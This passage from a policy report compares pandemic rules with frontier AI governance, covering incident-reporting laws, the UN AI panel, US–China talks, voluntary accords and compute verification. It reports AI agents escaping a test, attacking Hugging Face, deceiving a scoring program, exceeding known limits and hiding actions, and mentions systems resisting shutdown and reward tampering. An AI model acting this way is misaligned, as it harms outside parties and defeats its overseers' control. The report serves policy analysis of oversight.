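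The United States objected to the content. In *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), its health department, HHS, claimed that the amendments would let the WHO "order global lockdowns". This is wrong, because the Regulations define the WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice. The South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries that favoured the reform, also says the WHO gained no new powers.

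The United States then left the WHO. It says its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. A country can belong to the Regulations without being a member of the WHO, and the WHO's presentation lists the United States as a party, so the country probably still has a duty to report outbreaks. But the WHO has lost its largest government donor, and with it money for finding outbreaks that governments do not report.

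### The Pandemic Agreement and the price of a sample

Scientists need samples of a new germ, or at least its genetic sequence, to develop tests and vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a deadly bird flu virus after it learned that an Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia expected rich countries to buy up such vaccines and leave it with none. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on a scheme for sharing influenza viruses. Manufacturers that use the shared samples pay a yearly contribution and promise to provide some of their products in a pandemic.

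The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would extend this bargain to other germs. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of the relevant vaccines, medicines and tests as they made them. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. Unlike the Regulations, the Agreement binds only states that ratify it, and it takes effect only once 60 have done so.

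No state can sign the WHO Pandemic Agreement yet, because WHO members have not finished the annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. They missed their deadline of May 2026 and asked for up to another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations on Pathogen Access* (2026). In September they were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and how laboratories and sequence databases should take part, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), a report for an advocacy group that supports developing countries.

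The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) quotes the Brazilian co-chair, who saw "significant progress" on both access and benefits, and lists three more rounds between January and March.

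Rules for genetic sequence databases are hard to agree on because a sequence can be used without a physical sample. Vaccine designers, for example, began work on COVID-19 from the published genome. If anyone can download a sequence anonymously, nobody can make a company pay for using it. However, requiring users to register and accept conditions may delay scientists' access when they need the data most urgently.

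### Reporting AI failures

An AI developer that discloses a failure may lose customers or prompt regulation. Other developers can see that OpenAI's notice about the Medicare breach, which came months late, still led to a parliamentary hearing and a recommendation that Australia make such reports compulsory.

Since an AI failure is often easier to hide than an outbreak, p may be only 10%. If the other numbers stay the same, hiding the failure then leads to an average loss of 6, while reporting it leads to a loss of 40. Reporting would be the better choice only if being found out led to a loss of more than 400. A national law could make it the better choice through large fines, protection for staff who report a cover-up, and the power to search a company's records. The WHO has no such powers over a government. Companies could therefore report AI failures to their own governments more reliably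 than governments report outbreaks to the WHO. But the incentive to hide would return when a government had to tell other countries about a failure at one of its most valuable companies.

Disclosure may also become easier once a competitor has gone first. Anthropic and Meta announced their own incidents within weeks of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, but OpenAI's case may just have prompted them to search their records.

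The Medicare breach would have been reportable under the four questions in the Regulations. Its effects were minor, but two of the answers would have been yes, because it was unexpected and had already crossed a border. A rule limited to serious damage would not have covered it. The disadvantage of the four questions is that many trivial incidents would also be reportable, because AI agents act on foreign websites all the time.

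The power to follow up unofficial reports would also be useful. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked it, an international body with this power could have asked every large developer to check its records and reply within 24 hours. OpenAI did not make the connection until 19–20 July, so this might have saved two or three days. The deadlines for notifying an outbreak would be too long, though. Together they allow a government 72 hours, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted only three days.

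### Dangers that produce no patients

COVID-19 patients went to hospital whether or not their government wanted to report them, and the news reached the WHO within days. A dangerous ability in an unreleased model produces no comparable evidence. Outsiders may see the results of a failure, as Hugging Face did, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon injures nobody until someone uses it.

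Someone must therefore test for the ability before there is anything to report. If the law required developers only to report what they found, a developer could have less to report by testing less. The Regulations deal with a similar problem by requiring each country to maintain laboratories and other means of detecting outbreaks. An AI agreement would likewise need to require testing as well as reporting. The results would still be doubtful if a model could recognise the tests.

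Outside evaluators can make such tests more credible, but they need access to the model, and the developer will want something in return. While a country that shares a virus wants vaccines, a developer is more likely to ask for confidentiality, a chance to read the findings before publication, or assurance that regulators will not use them against it. METR's investigators, for example, let OpenAI redact non-public information. If a developer can demand too much, the public learns little from the evaluation.

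A developer is in a stronger bargaining position than Indonesia was. When a virus spreads, other countries soon have their own samples. Thailand, for example, confirmed a COVID-19 case on 13 January 2020. But no one outside the company has an unreleased model unless somebody steals it. Testing a model can also require less sharing, because an evaluator can run many tests over a network without receiving a copy, while a laboratory must have a live virus to study it and might let it escape.

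Governments of countries without frontier developers may also have something to trade. If an AI agent attacks a government's computers, that government will have logs that could help the developer understand what went wrong. It could offer to share them in exchange for early access to models that find flaws in its software, much as Indonesia wanted vaccines in exchange for its virus samples.

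## What governments have agreed on frontier AI since 2025

Advocates of joint action on frontier AI call for shared science, common monitoring and binding limits. By late November 2026 governments had a UN scientific panel, a few incident-reporting laws and several voluntary statements, but no treaty limiting what a developer may build. The Council of Europe's binding AI treaty, opened for signature in 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no compute or capability threshold.

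### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution on 26 August 2025. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. They write an annual report and briefs on particular issues to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel is not allowed to examine military AI, the area where rival governments trust each other least.

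The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that its main warning was that AI is advancing faster than scientists can understand it or governments can respond, so nobody can guarantee that it will not cause catastrophic harm. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quotes the sentence "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and reports that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. The lack of a guarantee does not by itself make a disaster likely. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner will not crash either, but regulators know roughly how often airliners crash, and no such rate has been measured for frontier AI.

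The report came out days before the United Nations held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July. The panel's reports inform this meeting, where all UN members can discuss AI but cannot impose obligations on one another.

In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and offered two explanations. The more ordinary one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the more worrying one is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel also discussed "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing the intended task, and "reward tampering", in which it interferes with the scoring itself.

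Better isolation of test environments would largely solve the problem described by the first explanation, but if the second is also right, a more capable agent may look for a way around that isolation. METR's investigation supports both explanations, because OpenAI's isolation was poor and some agents exceeded task limits they had recognised. The panel concludes that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people will be able to control more capable ones.

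According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the brief reviews practices from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, without recommending any. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, highlights incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered protections. Aviation's crash investigation rules combine the first two. Nuclear engineers use layers, so radioactive material must get through the fuel cladding, the reactor vessel and the containment building to reach the public. Network security teams also avoid relying on a single barrier. Lu warns that these practices may not be enough for more capable agents. Layers work best when they fail independently, but an agent that could plan its way past one might get past the others too.

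### Other scientific bodies

Governments also commissioned another international assessment of AI, the *International AI Safety Report*, at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio chairs this one too, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage those risks, while the UN panel also considers the benefits and how countries share them. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second, according to Time. Because Bengio leads both projects and they draw on much of the same research, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams.

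Governments have used scientific panels for other hazards. In 1955, when fallout from nuclear tests was alarming the public, the UN General Assembly set up a committee on the effects of atomic radiation (UNSCEAR). The United States and the Soviet Union were members from the start. Governments sent the committee their measurements, and it estimated people's radiation doses and the likely damage to their health. It still leaves safety standards to other bodies, such as the IAEA.

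The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, gives governments a larger role. They approve the summary of each major report line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. This also slows the process, and a full cycle of reports takes five to seven years. The UN's AI panel can work faster because no government has to approve its text, but governments that dislike its conclusions can also ignore them more easily.

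Scientists have also agreed on what to study. Singapore hosted a second international meeting on AI safety research in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* updates the list drawn up after the first meeting in April 2025 to account for the spread of AI agents and the growth of misuse, but it does not commit anyone to fund the research.

### What a panel can settle without company data

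One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. The UN panel could establish from published accounts alone that agents in a real company had broken out of a test and tried to deceive the program scoring them. It can also compare competing explanations, point out weak experiments and say where researchers disagree.

It cannot establish how often such failures occur. Suppose two companies each had 100 serious incidents last year. The first searched all its records with a method that finds 90% of incidents, so it reports 90. The second searched half its records with a method that finds 60%, so it reports 30. From the reports alone, the second company looks three times as safe. More generally, if a company searches a share s of its records and finds a share d of the incidents in them, the best estimate of the true number is

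reported incidents ÷ (s × d)

For the second company, that is 30 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6) = 100. Outsiders would need access to the company to check s. Somebody could measure d by hiding known incidents in the records and counting how many the search finds. A fair comparison also requires the number of runs, because a company that runs ten times as many agents will have more incidents even if its agents are equally well behaved.

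UN secretary-general António Guterres has invited experts from frontier developers and AI safety institutes to take part in the panel's work, according to Elbalad, an Egyptian news site. Their knowledge would help, but employees bound by confidentiality cannot hand over records, and a company that shares data voluntarily can choose what to share. UNSCEAR had an advantage over the panel because a government that doubted another's fallout figures could measure the fallout itself.

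### Laws on reporting incidents

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to report serious incidents, although New York's does not take effect until January 2027.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | RAISE Act | AI Act |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption |
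| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's financial regulator | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice gives 2–15 days |
| Duty to tell foreign governments | None | None | None for countries outside the EU |

California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

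- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

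California defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. New York's definition closely follows California's.

The Medicare breach would probably not qualify, for the same reasons as under Anthropic's proposed framework. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. The agents tried to deceive a scoring program, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI could argue that cheating a scorer did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

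The European law mainly requires reports of harm that has already occurred, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice, which most large developers have signed, allows two days for a first report on disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. It's unclear whether the law or the code covers a research model that a company has never put on the European market. This matters because an unreleased model did most of the damage to Hugging Face.

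Even a broader definition of a reportable incident would not have helped Australia much. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so California's reporting deadline would have been about 27 August at the latest, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to an emergency office in California. That office may pass reports to the US federal government, but no American law requires either of them to tell the country whose computers the agent entered. The EU can exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement, but it is not required to.

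For a warning to reach another country, the company has to tell its own government, which then has to tell the other government. These laws cover only the first step. The early notification treaty covers the second step for nuclear accidents. The nearest equivalent for AI so far is a channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026.

### The US–China channel

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article carried by ChinaTechNews, compares the two governments' announcements. Both describe a dialogue on the benefits and risks of AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text keeps "AI". The difference is harmless if both sides mean the same thing, but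 it could cause trouble later if one of them argues that the channel covers only systems far beyond today's.

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The early notification treaty for nuclear accidents specifies both, at least in outline.

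The governments had promised another exchange in November. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted a speech by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He said the two countries had established the dialogue and expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is more specific than the September announcement, but he also said they were still establishing the channel, and he gave no definition or deadline.

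Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly hour-long meeting amid new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. The summit does not seem to have added any rules for the channel.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose an agent in training at an American company breaks into the computers of a Chinese electricity company. Chinese officials might take it for an attack by American intelligence and retaliate. A call from Washington could explain what had happened, but the officials might not believe it, since a government that had ordered the attack would also have a reason to blame a runaway agent. They would be more likely to believe a call that came before they had noticed the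 intrusion, because a government has little to gain from exposing its own secret attack. Sending the agent's logs would also help, since Chinese investigators could compare them with their own. The White House could call early or send the logs only if the company had told it about the intrusion in time.

According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, Beijing suspended an earlier US–China hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little. A channel for AI incidents is most valuable when relations are bad, because either side is then most likely to suspect an attack. It would therefore be safer to agree in advance that neither side may suspend it.

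### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre published a joint statement on frontier AI. The official text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and 21 people from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries, perhaps because two of the people listed are from Finland.

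The leaders made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety procedures, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

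The first request is oddly worded, because only a government can make a test mandatory, and most of these governments did not promise to do so. The third request is the most ambitious. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the governments have agreed only to explore an institution, and have not agreed on what its inspectors could see. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

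The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The signatories are home to few frontier developers, so most of them can't limit frontier training directly, but they can regulate models offered in their markets. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to any company that offers a large general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company trains it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act, which is ordinary legislation rather than a treaty, is probably the strongest legal limit that any foreign government places on American developers.

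### The Paris Call and the White House accord

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, held an online meeting on 9 November that led to the "Paris Call for AI Safety and Security". Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), a Turkish report, gives the Canadian prime minister's office's list of signatories, which comprises six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil society organisations, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. All the countries except France had already signed the leaders' call. Press counts differ here too. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as an early supporter, but Japan is not on the Canadian list.

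The companies went further than the September statement could by making promises about their own conduct. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, they agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The tests should cover both malicious use and loss of control, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Global News reports that the signatories also plan a public collection of non-sensitive risk assessments in a standard format. This format would help the UN panel compare models more fairly, although the companies would still decide what was too sensitive to include. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

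Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign. However, cash.ch's *KI-Risiken* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attended, along with the British and Japanese prime ministers.

The US government has preferred a domestic arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) discusses a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading AI companies. He considers it a largely positive step towards self-regulation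 that leaves other questions unanswered.

A table of the signatories shows that the groups overlap little. It includes the signatories of a broader statement on AI from a February 2025 summit in Paris, as listed by Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025).

| Agreement | United States | China | France | Britain | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No | None |
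| Leaders' call, September 2026 | No | No | No | No | None |
| US–China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | – | – | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes | – | – | – | Six |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | Ten |

The dialogue and the channel are the only arrangements that include both of the countries that matter most, and neither sets any limit on AI systems.

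### What the main powers want

The United States opposes international regulation of AI. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". At the same meeting, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported a central role for the UN. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council about the dangers of AI, according to the Associated Press. Either the United States or China could veto any binding Council measure.

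Trump made a similar argument in his speech at the APEC summit in November. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said the technology had "some bad elements" that required care. His government's actions fit both remarks, since it accepts warnings, talks and voluntary controls, but not a foreign body with power over American companies.

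China speaks much more favourably of international rules. At the 2025 APEC summit, Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which might have its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. In 2026 he offered to help developing countries with AI and proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran. These plans are mainly about spreading the technology. They would give China influence, and they are hard to reconcile with limits on open-weight models. China's support for a central UN role is therefore weak evidence that it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

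Middle-sized countries have the clearest interest in common rules, because an AI accident abroad could hurt them and they have little say over the companies that might cause it. They don't all want the same thing. Norway and Finland want a new institution. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the November meeting that countries might choose to oversee models differently, Libnanews reports. Singapore signed the leaders' call, and its minister for digital development said cooperation must rest on practical work, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

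The next opportunity for Trump and Xi is the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, where they are expected to meet, according to The Straits Times. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could weaken the text. The UN's Global Dialogue will also hold its second meeting in 2027, in New York.

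### Do voluntary steps help or delay binding rules?

Supporters of voluntary steps can point to their speed. Ten companies accepted the Paris Call less than four months after the attack on Hugging Face, while the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have argued about verification since the 1990s. Voluntary practices can also become law. Several developers were publishing frameworks for managing catastrophic risks before California made them compulsory for the largest developers in 2025. The IAEA's voluntary guidelines likewise helped lead to the nuclear notification treaty.

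Critics reply that a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups told the US Senate, in a letter published by ARI (2026), that companies decide how far their voluntary commitments go. The coalition asked for compulsory independent audits and standards set by the government, and warned Congress not to replace strong state laws with a weaker federal one. Doing so could remove the reporting duties in California and New York.

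Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has no objection to the text of the Paris Call but told Global News that it would fail without regulators to follow it up. He pointed to the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police. The case shows a company using its discretion not to report, though it concerns a crime by a user rather than a frontier AI catastrophe.

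AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights organisation, also objects to waiting for a treaty. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiations would take years while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Enforcement would be quicker than a treaty, but hacking laws require intent, and that requirement would protect most executives, as it probably does in the Medicare case.

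Whether a voluntary step is worthwhile depends on how long it delays a binding one. Suppose it removes 20 units of expected harm a year, and a law that would otherwise arrive in three years removes 60. If the voluntary step causes no delay, it prevents 60 units of harm before the law arrives. If it delays the law by d years, it prevents 20 × (3 + d) units in total, but the world loses 60 × d units that the law would have prevented. The voluntary step is still worth taking as long as

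20 × (3 + d) > 60 × d, which means d < 1.5

So a delay of one year would be acceptable, but not two. If the law was never going to pass, taking the voluntary step loses nothing.

The last case probably describes an international treaty for now, since the United States rejects one and China has not offered to accept inspections, so the Paris Call and the incident channel are unlikely to displace anything better. Voluntary agreements are more likely to delay national law. The US Congress could pass binding rules without asking any other country, but companies that have signed the White House accord can tell legislators that a law is no longer urgent. A voluntary agreement would cause less delay if it had an expiry date and a public record of whether the companies had kept their promises. Neither appears in the published accounts of the White House accord.

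## Checking a limit on AI training: chips, data centres and computing work

The US–China dialogue and incident channel have no means of verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out, but they also set no limits that would need checking. Suppose the two countries went further and agreed to tell each other about every training run above 10^26 FLOP before it began, and to have outside evaluators test the resulting model before release. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* works through a similar case, in which two rivals want warning of each other's progress more than they want to stop it.

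Each government would need to establish four things about the other:

1. Its reports are true. For example, a run declared at 2 × 10^26 FLOP did not use ten times as much.
2. Its known data centres are not doing unreported training.
3. It has no large data centre that nobody has declared.
4. The model that a developer releases is the one that the evaluators tested.

Undeclared data centres are the hardest problem. A single example proves that a state has cheated, but proving that it has not means accounting for every place where it could have. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, calls this an asymmetric burden of proof.

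The agreement would also have a gap even if both sides fully complied. An unreleased model did most of the damage to Hugging Face, so a test before release would have come too late to prevent it. The other government would at least have known that the model existed if its training had passed the threshold.

### How big a run of 10^26 FLOP is

Inspectors cannot see FLOP, but they can see chips and electricity. Take a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second. In a large training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so each chip performs

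10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP

and the run needs

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000 chips

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, is about this fast. Including its share of the power for the server and cooling, each chip draws about 1.4 kW, so 29,000 of them need about 40 MW, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the same number format and draw around 2 kW each on the same basis. The table also includes a year-long run, because a developer can use fewer chips if it trains for longer.

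| Length of run | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 29,000 chips, 40 MW | 11,600 chips, 23 MW |
| One year | 7,900 chips, 11 MW | 3,200 chips, 6 MW |

Few companies would wait a year for a training run to finish, but a government that wanted secrecy might. An agreement could deal with slow runs by also covering any site above a certain computing speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Two would require a licence for sites that exceed 10^17 or 10^18 operations a second, the speed of 100 or 1,000 H100 chips.

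### Three approaches to checking

Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, discuss three complementary approaches to verification in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026). They call these approaches oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and stress that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how mature most of the hardware checks are. The table groups the main checks by approach, although several would fit under more than one heading.

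| Approach | Check | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Sales and customs data on chips | Usable now |
| | Register of individual chips | Near-term |
| | Power monitoring | Usable now to find large sites; near-term to identify AI work |
| | Locating chips by response time | Near-term |
| | Meters inside chips | Needs research and development |
| Proof | Checking training records by recomputation | Needs research and development |
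| | Secure areas inside chips | Needs research and development |
| Oversight | Site inspections | Usable now |
| | Staff interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Not rated |

A "near-term" check is one that needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

### Infrastructure: chips, buildings and electricity

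A chip register would assign every advanced chip an ID and track it from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because few companies make the parts. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies' plants could count new chips as they left.

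The register would give much less information about chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it had located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. It was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might remain unaccounted for. If these were as fast as an H100, they would be enough for about 34 runs like the one in the example.

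Satellites can find large data centres without the host's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but gives off about 10 MW of heat through cooling towers or large chillers. Few ordinary buildings of that size have cooling towers, so a building with them stands out. Smaller sites are harder to spot because one with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of air-cooled units found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container.

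Koopmanschap and Barten cite software that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. This one study shows that detection at 10 MW is possible, but not how well an intelligence agency would do with smaller sites. It also provides little evidence about sites that someone is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that nobody could then rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the 29,000 in the example.

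Electricity records can also help inspectors find data centres, though they are better for narrowing a search than for proving anything. Unlike most offices and shops, data centres use about the same amount of power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would need the electricity company's cooperation to see the records.

Inside a data centre that a state has declared, power meters can help show whether chips are training a model or answering users' questions. In ordinary training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in step, while chips answering questions start and finish at different moments. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can detect this synchronised training when the operator has declared only question-answering.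 *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual chips, using recordings of the current supplied to Nvidia's H200 during training, question-answering and work unrelated to AI. Some recordings contain training hidden in work declared as question-answering.

This research is promising, but a state that wanted to cheat would try to disguise its training. Ansari found in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Training that does not synchronise its chips would also lack the pattern that the first meter relies on.

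Some checks could be built into new chips. A server can send a chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within a hundredth of a second must be less than 1,500 km from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. More ambitious designs would count a chip's operations or stop it from working without a valid licence. One design would spread 10,000 tiny security circuits across a chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100's area.

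No working prototype of a governance-grade meter exists. Ansari reports estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If chipmakers began at the end of 2026, the meters would become widespread in mid-2032 at the earliest.

### Proof: checking the records

An operator could keep a log of everything its chips did, but a log is easy to falsify. Recomputation makes that harder. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version intended for customers who want to check an AI company's work, and governments could use the same idea:

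1. The operator divides the work into blocks and saves the state of the model at the start and end of each.
2. It computes a hash of each saved state, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. It gives the hashes to the inspectors.
3. The inspectors then choose some blocks at random, and the operator must produce the data for them. If the data do not match the hashes, someone has changed them.
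4. A computer that both sides trust repeats the work in those blocks. The results need only agree closely, because different chips round numbers slightly differently.

The operator has to hand over the hashes before it knows which blocks the inspectors will choose, so it cannot make only those blocks look right. The inspectors do not have to repeat the whole run, which would take as much computing as the original.

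Recomputation shows that a chip could have done the declared work, but the same site may also have done undeclared work. Inspectors therefore have to compare the declared work with what the site's chips could have done over the same period. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and the verified records account for 90% of their capacity. The remaining capacity, equivalent to 10,000 chips, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. If the records account for 99%, the remainder is equivalent to 1,000 chips, which would need eight years. The unexplained share has to be small, especially at a large site, where the same percentage represents more chips.

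Another way to narrow the gap is to record all the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this that lets inspectors replay the declared work without requiring the two sides to trust the same processors. Neither this nor recomputation reveals anything about a building that inspectors do not know exists.

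A zero-knowledge proof can in principle show that someone has carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data, but it takes far too much computing for frontier training. Ansari describes an alternative in which both sides run the check on a neutral cluster that they trust. Secure areas inside chips are another option. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is building software that would run there and report only whether a chip is training a model or running a particular one, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). Ansari thinks existing secure areas suit small tasks on a single chip better than a frontier training run spread over thousands of chips.

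Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* discusses a proposal for a much simpler check, in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips that should be idle. If a chip answers late, it may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor can tell that the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

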